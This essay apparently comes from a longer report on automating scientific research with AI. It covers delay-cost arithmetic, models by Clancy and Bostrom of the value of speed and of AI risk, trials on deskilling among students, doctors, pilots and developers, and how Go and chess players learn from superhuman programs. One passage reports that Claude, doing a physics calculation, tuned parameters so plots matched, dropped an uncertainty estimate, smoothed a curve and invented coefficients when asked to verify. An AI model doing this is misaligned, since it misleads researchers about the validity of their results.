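Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When *s* is very large, it gives almost the same answer as the simpler formula for a step that AI does instantly.

In a hypothetical ten-year research programme, physical experiments and trials take four years, human judgement and checking take two, and reading, coding and writing take four. When AI takes over a task, it does the work 100 times faster.

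| Years spent on | No AI | AI, with human judgement | Full automation of desk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical experiments and trials | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judgement and checking | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Reading, coding and writing | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 10 | 6.04 | 4.06 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.66 | 2.46 |

Keeping human judgement makes the programme 1.98 years longer. If the result would save 100,000 lives a year, 198,000 more people would die because of the delay. That is an enormous loss of life for the sake of something that scientists enjoy, even though AI with human judgement already achieves two-thirds of the possible saving in time. Making AI work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would hardly change the loss, because the fully automated programme would finish only about 20 days sooner.

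The number of lives lost to the delay depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything else waits while people do their checking. If they could do half of it while the trials ran, the delay would fall to about a year. The second is that the result saves lives. Delay causes almost no deaths in a science with little *clinical value*, the astrophysicist David Hogg's term for the power to help people directly.

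### When human judgement repays the delay

The example so far treats the results of both routes as equally good. Suppose instead that the programme might fail, that there is only one attempt, and that we count the benefits over 30 years. Full automation leaves 25.94 years to use a successful result, so with a 50% chance of success the expected benefit is half that, 12.97 years. Human judgement leaves only 23.96 years, so it needs a success rate of 12.97/23.96, just over 54%, to do equally well. An improvement of just over four percentage points would therefore offset the two-year delay.

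If human judgement raised the chance of success to 75%, the expected benefit would be 17.97 years. At 100,000 lives a year, the slower route would save about 500,000 more lives than the faster one.

This advantage disappears if everyone notices a failure at once and runs the programme again. Full automation can then fit in seven attempts before the 30 years are up, and human judgement four:

- Full automation: 0.5 × 25.94 + 0.25 × 21.88 + 0.125 × 17.82 + … ≈ 21.9 years
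- Human judgement: 0.75 × 23.96 + 0.1875 × 17.92 + … ≈ 22.0 years

The two routes are now about equal, because retries on the faster one make up for its failures. The case for human checks therefore depends largely on failures that go unnoticed. A good trial will usually show that a drug doesn't help patients. But if a mistake in an early analysis leads a system to discard an effective drug, that drug may never reach a trial, and nobody will find out that it works.

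Rerunning a programme is also less useful than the calculation suggests. It treats attempts as independent, but a system that failed because of a false assumption may well make the same assumption again. Each attempt also needs funding and trial volunteers. With unlimited retries, full automation would need an average of two attempts to succeed, compared with 1.33 for human judgement.

### Could AI shorten the trials too?

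The four years of physical work in the example limit how much faster the research can go, so it matters whether AI could shorten them. Amodei notes that cells take days or weeks to grow. Animal experiments can take months, and studies in people often take years, or decades if they measure long-term effects.

Amodei thinks much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to work out whether it is worth taking. A drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients in its trial, because the number required falls roughly with the square of the effect. Regulators also find it easier to approve a drug with a large effect. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would arguably have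 been enough. He believes that a really good drug could take about a year from start to finish.

But the vaccines are a favourable case, because during a pandemic researchers don't have to wait long for people in a trial to catch the disease. A very effective treatment for preventing dementia might need fewer patients in its trial, but researchers would still have to wait to see who developed dementia. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes AI will help develop cell models, animal models or simulations that better predict what will happen in people. These could eventually save a lot of time, but researchers can only tell whether a simulation predicts well by comparing it with what happens to patients, so they would need slow trials before they could trust it.

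Regulation is easier to change, at least in principle. Amodei believes that bureaucracy adds unnecessary time to trials. If he is right, governments could remove that delay now without replacing any scientists, so the lives saved would not count in favour of strong automation.

Bostrom, who mostly favours speed, thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach enough people worldwide.

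If AI does shorten the physical work, human judgement will take up a larger share of each programme, and a pace that seems tolerable while trials are slow could hold back many more discoveries. In the invented example, suppose that AI halves the time for experiments and trials to two years. The fully automated programme then takes 2.06 years, and the one with human judgement takes 4.04. The delay is still 1.98 years, but it now nearly doubles the programme's length. This matters most when each programme builds on the last. In twenty years, full automation would get through nearly ten programmes in a row, compared with nearly five with human judgement. With the original four years of physical work, the numbers would be about five and a little over three.

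### What a year of science is worth

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) used a model to try to estimate what is lost when science as a whole is delayed, which one invented programme cannot show. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he used to be frustrated when anyone doubted the value of faster science, but came to think it was a mistake to take that value for granted.

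Clancy compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. After a long lag, the pause lowers people's incomes by 0.25% in every later year and sets progress in health back by about seven months. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

He then subtracts the harm that science might do by bringing forward the day when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. To show how the two sides compare, he imagines a parent who could delay that day by a year by holding science back. Let *d* be the extra risk of dying in each year of the new danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an extra year of danger puts two lives at risk and costs 2*d*. But the grandchild would also lose the benefits of a year of science, which Clancy puts at 0.125% of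 lifetime welfare from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The parent should let science go ahead if

2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%

which means that *d* has to be below about 0.2% a year. In Clancy's more realistic model, the break-even point is about 0.13%. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so the new danger would have to be worse than that *every year* to cancel out the benefits of science.

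Forecasters expect much less extra risk. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks, about half of them subject experts and half superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of 0.0021% a year and the experts' 0.0385%. Even with the experts' figure, science does 48 times as much good as the cash gift. But only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of almost twenty.

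The result can reverse once Clancy includes the possibility that an engineered virus ends civilization. On the experts' forecasts, a pause would be better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of the welfare of everyone alive today. On the superforecasters' forecasts, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 such years.

Clancy's model leaves out the dangers of AI itself, so it is a poor guide to strong automation. It may also understate the biological danger in a world of AI scientists. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been doing the research, more than getting the materials. The research may be hard partly because it requires tacit knowledge. If a system can find cures without skilled biologists, someone could probably use a similar system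 to make a weapon without them.

The long lag also means that delaying a discovery harms people decades later. Clancy allows 20 years for a finding to become a technology in countries like the United States, and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person in the world. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, which leaves only about a 22% chance that they still hold after 74 years. Faster discovery by an AI scientist would not by itself shorten the 54 years. Anyone who cares only about saving lives has a strong reason to get existing treatments to poor countries sooner, which would take no work away from scientists. This doesn't fully answer the panelist, because the world could do that and also automate research.

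### Whose lives count

How bad a delay is depends on whether we count only people who already exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started with everyone who could ever live. If humanity could one day settle the stars around us, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, even on his most cautious estimate. That sounds like an argument for all possible speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (If the future lasts a billion years, 10 million years is 1% of it.)

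People who are alive now can't wait 10 million years. If only their interests count, speed matters much more, because they have to survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom made this point in 2003 and returned to it in 2026 with a model. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to extend this to 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

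(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares this to a patient with a fatal heart condition, who may be wise to accept a dangerous operation.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. The model also has a weight for quality of life, which can represent Togelius's fear of a world without meaningful work. If losing such work made life half as good, people should still accept a risk of up to 94% for 1,400 years of life. For 60 years, they should refuse even if there were no risk, because 60 years at half the quality are worth less than the 40 they already have.

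Bostrom also asks how long to wait for safer AI. The average person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of waiting, so waiting makes sense only while safety work reduces the risk from AI fast enough to outweigh that. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his basic model gives a wait of about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the wait is about nine years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, because they can learn most about safety by testing the real system. Research might benefit from a similar approach, with most of the human checking done when someone is about to act on a result.

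These delays are meant to improve safety, as are the ones that Pachocki and others in the industry have called for. Togelius wants to preserve human participation, which Bostrom's model counts only through its effect on quality of life. Bostrom concedes that waiting much longer for superintelligence could be worthwhile if effective anti-ageing treatments came from elsewhere. Human-led science might produce them, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and warns that he has left out important factors, including the interests of future generations.

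### Delays and permanent losses

When a cure comes two years late, medicine as a whole still gets it, but the people who died waiting never will, and nothing that happens later makes up for their loss.

A slower pace could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom worries that a short pause in AI development could turn into a ban in practice. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they can always wait a little longer. A rule that research must wait for people to understand it has a similar weakness. In the invented example, the delay is fixed at two years. But if machines produce results faster than people can understand them, the queue grows every year, and some cures near the back might never reach a patient.

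Going fast also risks permanent losses, the worst of which is extinction. Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Someone who shares Togelius's view might say the end of human science would do that. But most people who want faster automation would disagree, and Bostrom's figure of 10 million years supports waiting only if Togelius is right about the value of human science.

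It is harder to say whether the loss of human expertise could be reversed. A society that automated its science could train scientists again, as long as it still had people who could teach them. Once the last people with tacit knowledge of a technique had retired, recovering it might take decades. A government that had chosen a human-set pace could abandon it much more easily, since the AI systems would still be available. Going slowly at first therefore keeps more options open, but it delays treatments for patients who need them in the meantime.

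## How relying on AI affects the skills of experts and beginners

Psychologists have a well-established explanation of how relying on a tool can make people lose expertise or keep them from gaining it, and several recent randomised trials have tested this explanation on people who use AI.

### How a tool can raise performance and lower skill

People build a skill by trying something slightly too hard, seeing where they went wrong, correcting the mistake and trying again. A physics student working through a calculation has to remember the method, notice that the answer can't be right and find the faulty step. This is slow and often unpleasant, but practice that feels harder often makes learning last longer. Psychologists call obstacles that have this effect *desirable difficulties*. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies the idea to AI. If an assistant does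 the remembering, noticing and correcting, the student finishes sooner but misses practice she would have learned from.

Fan separates what people produce with a tool from what they can do without it. Let *K*₀ be a person's unaided ability at the start, and *K*₁ their unaided ability after using the tool for a while. The change is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Δ*K* is negative in deskilling, while in never-skilling it is zero, or much smaller than it would have been without the tool. In both cases, the work people do *with* the tool can improve, so we can't infer Δ*K* from that work.

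Mathematics lessons at a high school in Turkey provide a clear demonstration. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand students. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, some classes practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version called GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Then everyone took an exam without help. Compared with the classes that used books, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. (The 17% is relative. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the book group averaged 32 out of 100 in the exam, and the chatbot cost students about five of those points.)

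Students with GPT Tutor, which was designed with teachers' help, scored 127% higher than the book group in practice but about the same in the exam. Withholding the answers seems to have removed most of the harm. However, GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot got the answer right only 51% of the time, so Bastani and colleagues checked whether the chatbot's mistakes had misled students. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that the main problem was that students used it as a crutch.

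Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they had. Their teachers would also have missed the loss if they had looked only at the practice scores.

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. AI companies' records of millions of conversations cannot reveal this kind of loss, because they show only what people did with AI. The loss becomes visible when someone takes the tool away, or when the tool gives a wrong answer and the user can't tell.

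### Doctors and pilots

Unlike beginners, experts already have the skill and only need to keep it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether working with such a system changes how well doctors do without it, by comparing examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

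According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before they began using AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Such a fall could lead to more deaths from bowel cancer, because patients are less likely to develop and die of the disease when their doctors find more adenomas.

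But this was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Detection rates may have been falling anyway, or may vary with the season. The patients examined without AI may also have changed. HMP Global Learning Network reported that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, so a shift in their ages could move the rate a lot. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds were 31% lower after the AI arrived. But they could not adjust for everything, and staff may have preferred to use the AI on the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

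Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. They may instead have started to look less carefully because they had become used to a system that would point things out, and Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on "behaviour". A doctor can probably recover a habit of careful looking much faster than a lost ability.

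A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), went further by taking the AI away again. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

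| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep the gain, but found no evidence that they did.

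The trial doesn't rule out some deskilling. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds up to 24% lower after removal than before, though a loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland looks unlikely. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The experienced doctors may also never have relied on the AI, since it made no measurable difference to what they found. If they searched just as carefully while it was running, they were still practising, so we would not expect them to get worse.

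Airlines have worried about automation for much longer. Bastani and colleagues note that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less, so they could still fly safely when it failed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse. The study was small and measured only how well the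 pilots could fly at the time, so it can't show how much skill each of them had lost. But it suggests that experts who supervise a machine without paying attention may lose judgement sooner than manual skill.

### Learning something new with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how 52 people learned Trio, a library for making a Python program do several things at once. Most were working software developers, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. They had to write two short programs with it, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

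The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The people without AI also reported learning more, so these developers, unlike the students in Turkey, seem to have had some idea that using AI reduced how much they learned.

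The AI users gained very little in exchange. They were not significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four people without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
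|---|---|---|---|
| Got it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly got it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got it to write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

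The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over. If that held more widely, people could use AI and keep most of the learning with very little extra time. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Someone who asks follow-up questions is probably more curious or careful than someone who doesn't, and might have scored higher anyway.

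The results may also understate the effect of newer tools. Participants used a chat assistant, so they had to think about what they wanted to know before they typed. A coding agent requires much less from its user, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more knowledge when they use one. They also found that it can be hard to get people to practise without AI. In an early version of the experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did.

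The largest of these trials also tested whether AI makes people less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some people had an AI assistant that had been given the answers, and others worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, with no penalty for skipping or answering incorrectly.

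| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment based exclusions on a test given before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. So AI probably hurt unaided performance, but by less than the first experiment suggests,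 and the evidence that it made people give up is mixed.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time for adults to forget fractions, but the people who had used AI had missed some practice and may also have been less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen AI solve a problem in seconds, solving one by hand feels like more work than before. People who never struggle also don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the session. Irritation at suddenly losing a useful tool might produce similar results and wear off by the next day.

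In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who said they had ignored the AI solved the most, 89%. They had practised in much the same way as the group without AI, so their advantage probably came from the sort of people they were. This may also explain some of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

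Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. In Barcaui's trial, which Fan's review includes, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later, which suggests that the harm can last. But in Contractor and Reyes's supervised test of 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, participants became much better at comforting someone after practising with AI that judged and guided their attempts. Go and chess players have also learned from programs that beat them.

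Across these studies, people tend to learn when they do the thinking themselves and use AI to explain or criticise, but not when AI does the thinking for them. Fan considers this a strong but unproven hypothesis. Experimenters have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI, but nobody has randomly assigned how much thinking people do. Making people think harder doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who received only questions to reflect on often did nothing with them, while those who also got direct advice were more likely to improve their work. Much of the research is also weak. In a review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they were looking for.

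### How routine work trains scientists

None of these trials tested scientists at their own work. Trials with high-school students, software developers and people paid a few dollars to solve fraction problems can show that the mechanism exists, but not how strong it is in a laboratory over five or ten years. Even in medicine, where people have long worried about deskilling, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. There is even less direct evidence for scientists, and the case rests largely on personal accounts and arguments about how research training works.

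Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, makes the argument with an imaginary example. A new professor hires two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, and gives each a project that would take the professor a month or two. The students will need a year because they don't know what they are doing yet. Alice reads papers with a pencil in hand, gets stuck on a coordinate system and writes a plotting script that produces garbage. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, explain the statistics, fix the code and write the article. Their weekly meetings with the professor sound the same, and by the end of the year each has published one solid paper.

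The professor used those projects mainly to turn students into scientists, and that worked only for Alice. She can now follow a paper she has never seen before and sense that something is wrong with a plot before she checks it. Without the agent, Bob can do no more than he could at the start. The university can't tell the two students apart because it counts papers, which in Fan's terms measures output but not *K*₁. Bob is behaving sensibly, given how universities hire and promote people.

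The example illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it, and it probably exaggerates how little Bob would learn. He asks the agent to explain statistical methods, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for explanations as well as code scored about as well as those without AI. A professor could fairly easily discover what Bob doesn't understand by asking him to explain his analysis at a whiteboard, though a busy supervisor with a finished paper to submit might not think to ask.

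In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, tried working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in place of a student. He asked it to calculate the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide, the kind of problem he would give a second-year doctoral student. It was hard, but he was confident he could do it himself. He allowed himself only to type instructions, and never edited a file or pasted in his own calculations.

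Claude split the problem into 102 tasks and produced a professional-looking 20-page draft within three days. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. It had also dropped part of an uncertainty estimate because it looked too large, and smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. When he asked it to verify formulas, it invented coefficients that were not in the paper.

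The worst error was in the formula on which everything else depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not see the problem at first. It took him hours to confirm what was wrong, but Claude then fixed it after one instruction. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, and each one turned up more mistakes. He had two other AI models check the work. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

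The finished paper, which Schwartz considers a valuable contribution, took two weeks. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He now does all his research with AI and says he is learning constantly. He may well be right, but he has not tested himself, and the students in Turkey misjudged what they had learned.

According to Ergosphere, Schwartz could catch the errors only because he had done similar calculations by hand for decades, and if Bob had been in charge, the paper would have been wrong without anyone involved knowing. This is a reasonable reading, but it is based on one project with one expert and a model from 2025. Schwartz himself says that the kind of "grunt work" he handed to Claude is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and that it was a relief to be rid of it.

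His estimates also show that scientists already accept long delays in order to train people. If he can do a project alone in three to five months, then giving it to a student and waiting one to two years makes sense only because it also trains a physicist. That choice is now much harder to justify, because the same project takes two weeks with AI. Supervisors under pressure to publish may stop giving beginners this kind of work. Hao and colleagues found fewer junior scientists on teams using AI, which would fit this, but their finding mostly reflects older tools.

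Students may also see less reason to work at learning. In *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, Chua (2026) reported on a conference session in Denver where early-career physicists had come for career advice. One of Schwartz's slides read that AI "will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." A student who believes this might reasonably wonder why she should spend years learning to do calculations by hand.

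### Which research skills can people afford to lose?

People have long given up skills to machines, often without harm. Few people who own a calculator miss doing long division. Supporters of faster automation can argue that the same is true of research skills, and that scientists who no longer do routine calculations will have more time for harder problems. Schwartz, who makes a version of this argument, expects AI to let physicists take on more ambitious work and says he is already doing so.

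Fan points out that when earlier machines took over simple mental work, schools could move on to teaching more demanding kinds, but students now hand those over too. In Anthropic's records of 574,740 student conversations, students most often asked AI to create something (about 40%) or analyse something (about 30%), which educators usually rank among the most difficult kinds of mental work. It is not obvious what schools should teach next.

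Liu and colleagues also reply that a basic skill may be necessary for learning an advanced one. A calculator can do fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Their experiments did not test this, but it fits how mathematics courses work and explains why schools still teach arithmetic to children who will use calculators all their lives. Children need to understand what division does and roughly how big the answer should be, but they can do without the procedure for working it out on paper.

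Long division is safe to give up. A calculator almost never gets it wrong, and the user can state the problem completely, so the answer doesn't depend on any judgement by the machine. A rough estimate will usually catch a mistyped number. And once people understand division, doing another hundred examples teaches them almost nothing. A research skill that meets the same conditions is probably safe to lose too.

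Scientists would lose little by forgetting some technical details, beyond the ability to work quickly when AI tools are down. Schwartz hasn't compiled a program by hand in months, and he is glad not to deal with missing software libraries or the commands for moving a label on a graph. Ergosphere has no objection to using AI to look up a plotting command or the format of a reference. Shen and Tamkin took a similar view of Python syntax, and left questions about writing code out of their quiz. After people without AI lost time on string formatting in an early version of the experiment, the researchers gave everyone hints.

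Other skills meet almost none of the conditions. Schwartz had to know roughly what the answer should look like, which checks to demand and when a term looked suspicious. AI was unreliable at all of these, and he could not have written them down in advance as instructions. He had learned them largely by doing calculations that he no longer needed to do by hand. His sense of which ideas are promising, which he calls taste, also came from long experience.

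A lot of research work is routine for an expert but educational for a beginner. Schwartz probably lost little by letting Claude do integrals that he had done many times. A second-year student who did the same would get the answer but miss the practice that might later let her recognize a wrong one. Ergosphere says that the colleagues who use AI well "came to the tools after the training, not instead of it". This would explain why Schwartz and Ergosphere can recommend AI from experience while worrying about its effect on students.

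But experts still need some practice. Schwartz has gone back to writing his own papers, partly because he enjoys it and partly because it helps him think. Writing is one of the easiest tasks for AI to take over, and a scientist who leaves it to AI, as people leave long division to calculators, might give up some of her thinking too.

Ergosphere doubts that anyone can separate the boring parts of research from the important parts in advance, because scientists may find out only years later which afternoon of debugging taught them something fundamental about their data. Shen and Tamkin's results give this some support, since the people who worked without AI had their biggest advantage in finding errors, even though errors must have felt like a waste of time during the task. But if nobody could ever tell which parts mattered, scientists should not have handed any routine work to computers, and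 Ergosphere itself accepts using AI for plotting commands. Supervisors can divide the work roughly and correct the division when students turn out to be missing something. To notice this, they would have to test what students can do without AI, at least occasionally, because a published paper doesn't show it.

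## What people learn from machines that outperform them

Professional Go players have spent about a decade studying programs that no person can beat, and they have improved. Their tournament games show what they can do without AI, because they can't consult a program at the board, so their improvement shows that relying on stronger machines doesn't always make people weaker.

### Go after AlphaGo

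In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Superhuman programs that anyone could use followed in 2017, and professionals soon began to train with them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using up to the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, a superhuman program, pick its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the player's:

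decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A Go player's move can be scored by comparing it with the move the Go program KataGo would have made. If the player's move leaves a 52% chance of winning and KataGo's would have left 55%, the player loses three points and scores 97%. The average score barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

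Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and gave the game a higher novelty score the earlier this happened. Novelty had been falling for decades, as expected when the number of known sequences keeps growing, but it jumped when superhuman programs arrived. Before then, the first new move was usually a bad one, scoring 0.61 percentage points below the same player's other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

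Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves. But about 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although players can't have memorised the right replies, because by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. The players seem to have learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions.

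The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and Shin and colleagues don't claim to have proved each causal step. After 66 flat years, though, the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence. A bigger problem is that KataGo may give higher ratings to the style players learned from similar programs, which would exaggerate the improvement.

The improvement also came with a loss of variety. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard patterns that professionals play in the corners of the board, defined as the first eight alternating moves there. Players had refined these patterns over a very long time so that neither side came out ahead. After a superhuman program became public in February 2017, the old favourites quickly fell out of use. One pattern that players had almost never used rose to 18.7% of the total, and the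 new patterns were better balanced than the old ones. But the combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been about 8 to 13% for 15 years, rose to as much as 37%.

This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can abandon tradition and all adopt the same few replacements. They can also combine the same corner patterns into new whole-board sequences. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where they can't prepare with a program. Losing variety in the opening may not matter much in a game, but it would be more serious if all scientists adopted the same machine-approved method and it had a flaw.

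A commenter on the forum post *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* recalled that programs displaced valuable exchanges between players at their Go school, and argued that the programs are worse partners for reviewing a game because they are so strong.

### Teaching new ideas to chess grandmasters

Chess players have had superhuman programs for longer. Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, writes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation, although the best programs often play in a way "too far past the human frontier" to understand fully. He doesn't try to separate the programs' effect from other causes, such as better databases and more chances to play strong opponents online. But players can evidently learn from a program without understanding its every move.

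Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such ideas deliberately. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for concepts in its internal activity, which they recorded as a list of numbers *z* for each position. They represented a concept as another list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

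*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

where *z*⁺ comes from the line of play that AlphaZero chose and *z*⁻ from a line that it considered and rejected. A concept is therefore something that distinguishes AlphaZero's plans from worse ones. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program to play similar positions better, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

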